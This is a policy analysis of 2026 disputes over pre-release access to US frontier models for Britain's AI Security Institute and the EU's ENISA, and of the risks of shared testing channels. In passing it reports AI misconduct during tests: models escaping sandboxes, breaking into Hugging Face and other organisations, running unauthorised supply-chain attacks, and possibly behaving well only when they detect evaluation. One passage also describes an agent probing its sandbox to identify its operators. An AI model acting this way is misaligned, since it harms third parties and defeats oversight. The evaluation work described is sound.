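On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

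The senior American official gave two reasons. The government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. It also wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument is reasonable for models that are good at hacking. If a model can find thousands of unknown flaws, American agencies would want to fix their own systems before more people have access to it. But this justifies only a delay, which should be short if AISI can store the model's credentials securely. It doesn't explain why the two governments couldn't test the model at the same time, as they did with o1.

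Even a short delay can use up most of an access window. Suppose a developer has a model ready ten working days before launch. If the US review takes seven days, AISI has three left, the same as it had with Claude Opus 4.6. If the review takes all ten, AISI gets no access before launch, even though nobody has formally refused it.

It is also unclear which models the request affected. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither company confirmed that, and there appears to be no public record of whether AISI tested any of the three models before launch.

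The White House had still not published its testing framework (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check whether it contained a rule about foreign testers.

### The reversal, and the 17 days

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes. The next day Narayan confirmed on the record that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this. No named American official appears to have confirmed the request or its withdrawal.

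Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between two newspaper reports, on 24 September and 11 October, and doesn't measure how long AISI went without a model. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without a British test on 1 September, 40 days before the reversal, and must have withheld it from AISI for some time before that. The White House may also have made its request well before Politico heard of it.

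The reversal came too late for AISI to test Mythos 5.1 before its first users had it. Neither Anthropic nor the British government appears to have said whether AISI received the model later. If it did, AISI could still have found flaws for Anthropic to fix.

Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

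His caution still seemed justified at the start of December. On 30 November Anthropic announced that verified security teams in the US public sector could use a newer model, Mythos 5.2, through a cloud service for American government work (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026)). There appears to be no public statement on whether AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such a statement would be the best evidence of whether the October agreement works in practice, because Mythos 5.2 is a direct successor to the model AISI missed.

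On the same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a wider deal on AI in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Britain will hold the group's presidency that year. A G20 deal could include a commitment on testing, but after Bletchley, Britain has good reason to ask for specific terms.

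### Why Britain lost access

Anthropic's own choice, control by the US government, or AISI's lack of legal power could explain the loss. Comparing how developers treated AISI with different models that year helps to judge between these explanations.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI test it before launch? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Yes | Anthropic's statement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes | Cabinet Office statement |
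| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Financial Times report; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not public | Politico reported a White House request two days later |

The best evidence that Anthropic made its own choice is that OpenAI let AISI test Astra at around the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also had a motive, because Mythos 5 had taken most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July cyber tests. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its security, and its review of AISI's transcripts was still unfinished in September, according to Ticong. But an OpenAI model had taken some of the unauthorised actions too, and OpenAI kept working with AISI. Anthropic also gave comparable American organisations access to Mythos 5.1, so it can't have objected to outside testing in general.

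The US government's role explains why nationality mattered. Anthropic limited the model to American organisations and linked wider access to its talks with the government. The senior official's claim that US review had come first for every new frontier model is consistent with this explanation. Astra isn't necessarily an exception, because US officials may have finished reviewing it before AISI began.

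The timing weakens this explanation. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. An order would have had to reach Anthropic before the 1 September launch to have that effect, and no public evidence shows that one did. Anthropic may instead have anticipated what the government wanted, after losing the use of two models in June. US government pressure was probably the main cause, but the evidence is much stronger for later models than for Mythos 5.1.

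Britain had no remedy when it lost access because AISI lacked legal power. That lack of power cannot explain the timing, because AISI had no more power in June, when it did get access. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

A British law requiring tests of models sold in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. But it could have applied to Fable 5.1, and a well-written law could have required Anthropic to let AISI test the model underlying both with its safeguards removed. If the US government had then forbidden Anthropic to comply, the company would have had to choose between obeying its own government and selling Fable 5.1 in Britain.

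Whether partners would have helped depends on which explanation is right. If Anthropic was worried about AISI's security, it needed proof that AISI had fixed the problem. Other institutes could have supplied some of that proof by inspecting AISI's new controls, but a joint demand for access would not have addressed the worry. If Anthropic thought it could manage without AISI, a joint position might have changed its mind, provided the American testers joined, because they were the closest substitutes for AISI and were already working with Anthropic.

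A bloc without the American institute would have been much weaker, because Anthropic could still have turned to that institute. But the institute was part of the US government, which in September 2026 wanted AISI to wait.

### Why access came back

The Telegraph credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the US government, and also credited a recent AI summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Burnham and President Trump had met in New York on 22 September, but whether they discussed AISI is not public. Although ministers have an incentive to claim credit, lobbying is the best-supported explanation, because someone evidently asked the White House to change its position and British officials are the obvious candidates. This does not explain why the White House agreed.

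AISI's usefulness to the United States may partly explain why Britain regained access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The two institutes had assessed Kimi K3 together in July, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in the United States use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. If AISI stopped seeing American models, US officials would lose a second opinion on them. But AISI had been just as useful in September, when the White House made the request, so its usefulness probably gave British officials a good argument but was not enough on its own.

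The reversal may also have been part of a wider change, and Reuters read it as a sign of a softer American position on international AI safety. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But Trump still argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and companies had just signed a self-regulation accord in Washington. Stricter rules at home also don't necessarily make a government more willing to share models abroad, so the reporting requirement is limited evidence of a softer position.

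Britain may have regained access for simpler reasons. The White House had asked for a delay until its own review, and by October officials may have finished reviewing the models that worried them most. AISI had also completed its security improvements by 1 October, which would have removed one reason for Anthropic to hold back. Neither government has cited these as reasons.

Partner countries might have made Britain's lobbying more persuasive. France, Germany and Canada could have told the White House that they also relied on AISI's findings, and that keeping models from AISI would leave several allies less prepared for AI-driven attacks. Britain would still have negotiated its own access. This sort of support is easy to organise and doesn't require any country to wait for the others.

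### The case that a bloc would have made things worse

A formal joint position could have harmed Britain's chances. Britain had to persuade the White House, whose stated concern was security. Giving a powerful hacking model to one close ally is a limited risk, but every additional institute means more staff with access and more systems to protect. A request for ten countries would therefore have been harder to grant than a request for one. Britain could not have promised that its partners' security was as good as its own, which was itself in question after July.

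A bloc could also have looked like an attempt to regulate American companies from abroad. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web explained that, if so, Americans could see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access as foreign governance of their technology. CAISI's official duties include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation, so it would have had grounds to oppose the bloc from inside the Network.

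Each member of a bloc would have brought its own disputes with the United States. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. This was one commentator's view, but it shows how an unrelated dispute can enter a negotiation about testing. Including the EU would have added disputes over European technology rules, and the White House could have refused access to every member because of a dispute with one.

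Negotiating alone can also be faster. British officials could make an offer or accept a compromise without consulting other countries, and the public part of the dispute lasted 17 days. The EU's cybersecurity agency had needed months of talks to get Mythos 5, and in September it did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

These arguments are strong when the developers' home government can veto access and has a close relationship with the country asking for it. They are weaker for institutes that lack Britain's intelligence ties, technical staff or direct contact with the White House. Kenya's institute, for example, would be unlikely to get the same result from a few weeks of private lobbying. Britain's success did not give other institutes access, and the US government can ask developers to suspend Britain's access again.

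## Negotiating as a bloc: the European Union and Anthropic's Mythos

In 2026, Britain dealt with Anthropic on its own, while the European Commission negotiated with the company on behalf of 27 countries. Several of those countries had bodies that could have asked for access themselves. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, France launched INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and safety, in early 2025, and Spain has an agency, AESIA, that monitors safe use of AI. Germany has a national cybersecurity agency, the BSI. The Commission's talks over Anthropic's Mythos models are therefore the nearest existing case of joint bargaining.

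The EU is an imperfect comparison for a group of AI safety institutes. Such a group would have to choose a negotiator and agree on what each member will insist on, whereas the EU already had an executive to speak for it. But the EU's members had not publicly promised to avoid separate talks. ENISA, which was to use the model, is the EU's cybersecurity agency, not an AI safety institute.

### Shut out in April and May

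Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and limited it to 12 named American companies and about 40 other organisations. AISI had already tested it. When Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, only the BSI said it was in talks with Anthropic. Those talks gave the BSI some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it.

On 17 April the Commission confirmed that it was also talking to Anthropic. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, pointed out that Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, which covers risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. This gave the Commission a reason to ask questions, but the duty to assess risks did not oblige Anthropic to hand over a model. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*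 reported that by mid-May the Commission had tried for weeks to get access without success.

Other European institutions added pressure. The president of Germany's central bank called for all relevant institutions to have access, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). The European Central Bank called in banks after learning that Mythos had found flaws in financial software widely used in the eurozone, according to The Next Web. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to ask that ENISA get the model. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

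OpenAI was much more forthcoming and offered its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses. Meanwhile, Regnier reminded Anthropic that the AI Office's enforcement powers would begin in August, and said the Commission would then make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

### The offer to ENISA

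In late May, Commission officials went to San Francisco to ask for access. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Dubois and Murgia reported on 1 June in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (2026) that, according to an ENISA spokesperson, the two sides were still agreeing on the conditions.

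The offer is some evidence that a bloc can get what its members could not get alone. The BSI had been in contact with Anthropic since at least 11 April (*Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026)), but at the start of June the British government was the only known user outside the United States. Regnier attributed the offer to the Commission's "strong bilateral co-operation" with Anthropic.

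But at about the same time, Anthropic gave another 150 companies in 15 countries access to Mythos, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*, and expected to offer models of the same class to all its customers within weeks. ENISA might have received an invitation in that expansion without the Commission's help.

### Why access took until September

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The confirmation came 101 days after news of the offer and about five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model.

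The two sides spent part of that time negotiating terms. A source told Pisonero Hernández (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*) that the European side wanted a framework that guaranteed "secure access". The two sides also had not settled how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems, Dubois and Murgia reported. An agency that uses Mythos to search its networks for flaws could reveal those flaws to Anthropic, which runs the model. An institute that tests a model on a simulated network has much less to protect, so it could probably settle this point faster.

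The US government was the other obstacle. Anthropic had reportedly told the Commission that it needed the US administration's permission (TeckNexus, *Anthropic Mythos Model*). A US export order on 12 June then led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. The Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). It also raised the matter with the White House.

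Britain did no better at that point. It asked for an exemption, and the White House said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The same article lists ENISA among the organisations the order cut off. But the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to "effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)), so ENISA had apparently lost the prospect of access rather than access it already had.

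The order was in force for only 18 of the 101 days. After the US government lifted it on 30 June, Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. The Commission did not confirm ENISA's access until 72 days after the order was lifted. In July an Anthropic representative told members of the European Parliament that the company was working with the US government on a "sustainable framework" for customers and governments abroad (IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). Anthropic was evidently still considering the US government's wishes when it dealt with Europe.

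Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay to talks over the nature and scope of ENISA's access, and to the American restrictions. It mentions no dispute among the member states, which is weak evidence against the worry that disagreement among members slows blocs down. The evidence is weak because the EU has a common executive, and ten institutes without one could find it harder to settle their differences.

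### Access to a model already in use

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic had released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The model was restricted, but other organisations were already using it, so ENISA did not get pre-release access.

Few of the terms are public. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and in September it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. There also appears to be no public information on how long the access lasts, or whether ENISA may publish its results or remove the safeguards.

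The restriction to defence makes ENISA's task different from AISI's. A defender uses the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems. ENISA may learn a lot from that work about the harm the model could do if misused, but a defensive licence might not allow it to attack the model's safeguards, as AISI does.

It is also unclear how much the 27 countries gained. The Next Web wrote on 1 June that member states would probably want Mythos findings for their own cybersecurity agencies, and that banks would want direct access rather than relying on ENISA. The BSI's talks in April are the clearest sign of a member state acting for itself. Neither the BSI nor INESIA appears to have said publicly whether it later received Mythos 5. The Commission does not appear to have said whether ENISA can share its results with them. If ENISA can't, the bloc negotiated access for only one agency, and member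 states still have to ask for their own access.

### The Commission's powers since 2 August

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluating a model and allows the Commission to ask for its weights and source code. AISI has to negotiate for all the terms that this regulation gives the Commission. The Commission adopts a decision that lists the access it wants and sets a deadline. It can specify a minimum speed and capacity, so that a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. The developer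 must also not impose limits that substantially obstruct the evaluation.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. Before it does, it must consider their ties to developers, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. A national institute that has its own binding access agreement with a developer might therefore have to show that it is independent enough to help, which could complicate its country's role in a joint European evaluation.

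The Commission could quickly use its emergency power to keep a model off the market, because it doesn't have to open formal proceedings first. A fine takes longer, because the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The threat of a fine may influence a company's behavior over several years, but it can't resolve a dispute about a model due for release next week.

These powers may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos 5. The Commission confirmed that access only 39 days after the powers took effect, and Regnier had warned Anthropic in May that they were coming. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before they took effect, and the Commission attributed the result to "constructive" work with the company. The Commission has not said whether pressure made a difference, and there is no public sign that it formally demanded the model.

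The Commission's legal case was also uncertain. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, argued in April that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. By September the Commission had a better argument, because Anthropic was again selling Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The new powers probably strengthened the Commission's position, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

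### The requests of October and the reports of December

The Commission's first known use of its powers concerned safety incidents. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

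Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered security, external testing, and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting the same day to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission's *AI scientific panel*).

The questions about outside testing could help the Commission in future negotiations. If developers have to describe the access they give other testers, the Commission may learn what AISI and CAISI receive and ask for the same. Confidentiality rules could prevent it from sharing that information with the rest of the Network.

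On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and reports that it was still assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still collecting documents on the incidents.

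### Does the law reach testing before release?

The incidents have raised the question of whether the AI Act covers tests that developers run before release, which matters to any institute hoping to use EU law to get early access. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a system on the market or into service. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the developers' tests.

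People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an agent's accidental escape fits that term poorly, even if the agent breaks into a real company. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the act uses the term for temporary tests outside the laboratory that involve human participants and need prior approval.

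The Commission may have a stronger argument when a company uses an unreleased model internally. According to The Decoder, EU guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service offered in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. This could cover some unreleased models that a developer's staff use to run its European services, but probably not a model that exists only in a test environment.

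In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that the law requires developers to evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. This suggests a need for early checks, because the Commission would struggle to make sure that developers had evaluated a model properly if it could look at the model only after release. However, a duty on developers to test their own models does not automatically give a regulator the right to test them too.

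Even a successful case against OpenAI or Anthropic would not settle that point. It could establish that a developer is responsible for what its models do during testing, which would make a later demand for early access easier to defend. Until the Commission makes such a demand and a court upholds it, other institutes should not assume that negotiating alongside the EU would give them a right to access unreleased models.

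### The EU and Britain compared

The table compares access to four models launched in 2026. The powers listed for ENISA belong to the Commission, which could use them on the EU's behalf.

| Model and launch | Agency | Purpose | Legal power | Wait after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | AISI | Safety testing | None | None; tested before launch |
| Mythos Preview, April | ENISA | Cyber defence | Not enforceable until August | No access by 1 July |
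| Mythos 5, June | AISI | Safety testing | None | None; tested before launch |
| Mythos 5, June | ENISA | Cyber defence | Enforceable from 2 August | About three months |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | AISI | Safety testing | None | No access before launch; later access not public |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | ENISA | Not public | Enforceable | No access by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | AISI | Safety testing | None | None; tested before launch |
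| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | ENISA | Testing; terms not public | Enforceable | About a week at most |

Britain had earlier access than the EU to three of the four models, and neither had access to the fourth before launch. But this doesn't show that negotiating alone works better, because Britain and the EU differed in too many other ways.

AISI had worked with Anthropic since 2024 and had more than 100 technical staff. The AI Office was larger overall, but only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Decoder argues that Anthropic was willing to cooperate and that the EU's main problem was that it had no counterpart at AISI's technical level. Splitting the EU's request into 27 national ones would not have solved that problem.

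AISI and ENISA also had different purposes. AISI could offer to find faults in a model before launch, while ENISA mostly wanted to use the model to protect European systems. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to involve AISI early, but it could involve ENISA later without losing any safety testing. Britain's close security ties with the United States may also have helped, although Britain did not get an exemption in June.

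ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its launch but waited months for Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI's speed suggests that dealing with a bloc isn't a serious obstacle in itself. The Commission's new powers can't fully explain that speed, because OpenAI had already offered Europe a cyber model in May.

In a fair test, a country and a bloc with similar staff and similar ties to the United States would ask the same developer for the same model at the same time. Germany and the EU come closest. The BSI and the Commission were both talking to Anthropic in April, and neither could test Mythos Preview, but the EU's agency had an offer by June. This slightly favours the bloc, though there appears to be no public record of what the BSI asked for or whether it kept asking.

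The EU's experience is also weak evidence of how a bloc without a regulator would fare. The Commission's leverage came mainly from the EU's large market and the prospect of fines, and would have existed even if Anthropic had seen no value in ENISA's tests. Institutes that can only offer to test models would lack this leverage, and could expect to gain from negotiating together only if one institute's tests could replace another's.

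### Proposals for wider cooperation

Several proposals would extend cooperation on access beyond the EU, though mainly for cyber defence or technological independence rather than safety testing. The most practical is the Commission's planned "European Blueprint for structured access". Virkkunen said in July that it would help developers and European organisations decide who gets advanced models and on what terms, and provide a basis for "alignment with international partners". The Commission also planned a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026, and wanted extra capacity for evaluating models by 2027.

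Countries outside the EU could adopt the same security rules and ask developers for the same terms. This would answer Nick Clegg's complaint about different demands in every country, and leave each country free to sign its own agreement. But the EU designed the blueprint for organisations that want to use a model, so institutes would have to add terms for early versions, for removing safeguards and for publishing results. A country outside the EU would not gain the Commission's power to fine a developer that refused.

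The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes starting with a lasting dialogue between the EU and the United States and using it to build a global coalition. It cites the Commission's July plan, growing calls from industry for closer cooperation, and a US-EU commitment to seek mutual recognition in cybersecurity, under which each side would accept some of the other's checks. Including the United States might avoid an American veto, but it would also give Washington a say in the coalition's demands. A dialogue on governance would fall far short of a common negotiating position towards developers.

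Others concluded from the events of June that Europe should depend less on American companies. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called for greater European digital autonomy, and French leaders urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, a French AI developer. A strong European model would improve the EU's outside option for cyber defence, because ENISA could use it if Anthropic or the White House refused access. It would be much less useful for safety testing, since an institute can't learn what an unreleased American model can do by testing a French one.

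Britain's plan to work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada is closer to a partnership of middle-sized countries, but there is no public sign that it includes joint negotiations with developers. If it did, France and Germany would have to work out how these fit with the Commission's own negotiations, because a developer that received separate requests from the Commission and France could accept the less demanding one.

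## Keeping a shared access channel from becoming a single point of influence

Institutes that negotiate together may end up sharing an access channel, meaning one agreement, contact or technical connection through which they all reach a developer's models. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is close to a shared channel, because the EU negotiated it for a single agency, and 27 countries may have to rely on what that agency learns.

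A shared channel saves the developer from dealing with each institute separately, and it can give a small institute access it would never get alone. But anyone who controls the channel can influence every institute that depends on it. A shared channel can fail in at least five ways, and most of the remedies involve keeping some part of the arrangement separate.

### One refusal shuts out every institute

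If all the institutes rely on one contract, the developer can block access for all of them with a single refusal. It can let the contract expire, or it can dispute a clause that matters to only one member, and no institute can test until the dispute ends.

Separate contracts limit the damage when a developer refuses one institute access. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, comparable American organisations still had access. Under a single contract, Anthropic would have had to give AISI access or refuse everyone. That might have helped AISI, but might also have left no outside institute testing the model.

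No group of AI safety institutes appears to have lost access in this way, probably because none has shared a contract. Members of a group have reason to worry if the developer's engineers refer members' technical questions back to the group's coordinator, or if all their access expires on the same day.

To keep a shared channel from becoming a single point of influence, each institute can have its own contract, login and technical contact with each developer, with contracts that end on different dates. This adds paperwork, since three institutes dealing with four developers would need 12 contracts instead of four, and ten institutes would need 40. A standard contract would reduce the legal work, but each developer would still have to support several connections in the busy weeks before a launch.

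### One member's government controls the channel

If one institute holds the logins, schedules the tests and passes on the results for the whole group, its government can delay the other members' access or classify findings before those members see them. The developer's home government can also interfere by instructing the developer, as the White House did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI.

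In *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) described AISI's access as "a system of patronage" that depended on American companies and, officials suspected, on the US government. The article appeared six days before Politico reported the White House's request.

A general promise to share access does little to keep a shared channel from becoming a single point of influence. According to AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to "share model access". Two years later, that agreement did not get AISI access to Mythos 5.1. There is no public sign that AISI invoked it, and such a vague promise would have been hard to enforce.

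Delays that affect only foreign members suggest that a government has taken control of the shared channel. The same is true if the lead institute starts sending its partners summaries instead of full test records.

The developer could give each institute access directly and commit contractually to telling all of them whenever a government asks it to hold a model back, and for how long. This would expose interference but not prevent it. A secrecy order could forbid the notice, and a government that resented the commitment might discourage the developer from signing. The institutes could also take turns as coordinator, although they would lose some experience at each handover.

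### Institutes soften findings to protect the group's access

An institute that publishes a damaging result under its own agreement mainly risks its own access. In a shared channel it risks everyone's, so its partners have a reason to ask for milder wording. Without lying, the institute can write that the safeguards have room for improvement instead of writing that they failed, and it can move the most alarming result to a confidential annex.

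There is no public evidence that an institute has done this. AISI has published unwelcome results about companies it depends on. On 28 September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.) This is good evidence that AISI can be frank, though published results can't show what an institute left out.

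Gaps in a public report are weak evidence that an institute has softened its findings. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that AISI would withhold detailed results and methods to prevent manipulation. Unpublished findings may also reach the people who need them by other routes. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says they feed into daily work with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Stronger signs of softening are wording that gets milder from draft to draft without new data, or results that are consistently more favourable than those of other testers who had the same model.

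Institutes can protect themselves by publishing separate reports and keeping dated first drafts for an outside reviewer to inspect. Separate reports also preserve useful disagreements. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI and Anthropic each analysed why Mythos 5 had attacked a public software project during AISI's cyber tests in July.

Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could still be dangerous in ordinary use. A joint report might not have clearly separated the two explanations.

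More reports also mean more false alarms. If each of three institutes had a 10 percent chance of wrongly reporting a danger, and their errors were independent, at least one would do so 27 percent of the time. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000), a review of when governments should have several regulators, offers a reason to accept this. If two reviewers each approve a bad project 20 percent of the time, it gets through 4 percent of the time when both must approve it and 36 percent when either can approve it alone. Requiring both to approve also blocks more good projects, so it makes most sense when a mistaken approval could threaten public health or security.

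### Every institute receives the same version and information

A developer that serves a group of institutes through one channel will probably give them all the same version of the model and the same briefing. If that version behaves differently from the public one, or the briefing omits a weakness, all the institutes can miss the same fault. Their agreement will then look like strong confirmation that the model is safe.

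The developer doesn't have to pressure anyone for this to happen. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models a government that pays a regulator to report on a firm's costs but can't judge how accurate the report is. The firm offers the regulator less accurate information for free. The regulator passes it on and saves the expense of finding out for itself, while the firm profits from the inaccuracy. Both sides prefer this outcome, so it requires no bribe or secret deal.

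The US workplace safety regulator relied on industry consultants when it set limits on vinyl chloride in 1974. The consultants estimated that the rule would cost companies $1 billion, but the actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. An institute with a week to test a model may be just as tempted to rely on a developer's ready-made account of its safeguards.

In the closest documented case in AI testing, the British and American institutes in 2024 received an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools, but both noticed the problem and warned readers about it.

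Institutes can also share blind spots that don't come from the developer. Several national institutes use AISI's Inspect software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so an error in it could affect them all. AISI wrote that the settings it used in the July tests, including open internet access, had been "common practice" among evaluators, so other institutes might well have made the same mistake.

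The clearest sign of this failure comes late, when outsiders quickly find a serious flaw in a model that every institute had passed. An earlier sign is that the institutes' draft reports all rely on the same documents from the developer.

Institutes reduce the risk by using separate test plans that the developer doesn't see in advance. One institute could also test an early version of the model while another tests the final one, and at least one should get the developer's original test records as well as the briefing. But if their results differ, the institutes may not know whether the version or the method caused the difference. To find out, they could run a short common test on both versions, though this would take time from their other work.

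### One leak costs everyone access

If institutes share a login or a document store, a developer that discovers a leak may not know which one caused it, and could reasonably cut them all off until it finds out. Even if it knows, a single contract shared by all the institutes may not let it suspend one and keep working with the rest.

This risk grows with the size of the group. Suppose each institute independently has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a given year. If any leak closes the shared channel, three institutes face a 6 percent chance of losing access that year, and ten face an 18 percent chance. Separate channels would not make leaks less likely, but each institute could expect to lose access only through its own leak, a 2 percent chance each year.

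No institute is known to have lost access because another leaked information. But the model under test can itself be a security risk. AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent with internet access could have passed similar information to outsiders.

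Shared passwords and unexplained data transfers are warning signs. Each institute should have its own accounts and individually marked copies of documents, so the developer can trace a leak and suspend only the institute responsible. The contract could also require that institute to close its own access, as AISI did after the July incident, and then set a deadline for an outside review.

Marked documents are harder to pass to a partner, so the institutes would have more trouble comparing findings. The smallest institutes, which benefit most from a shared channel, might also be unable to afford the required security.

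### Why dividing oversight can make capture harder

The economic theory paper *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that dividing the supervision of a firm among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture, where a regulator serves the firm instead of the public.

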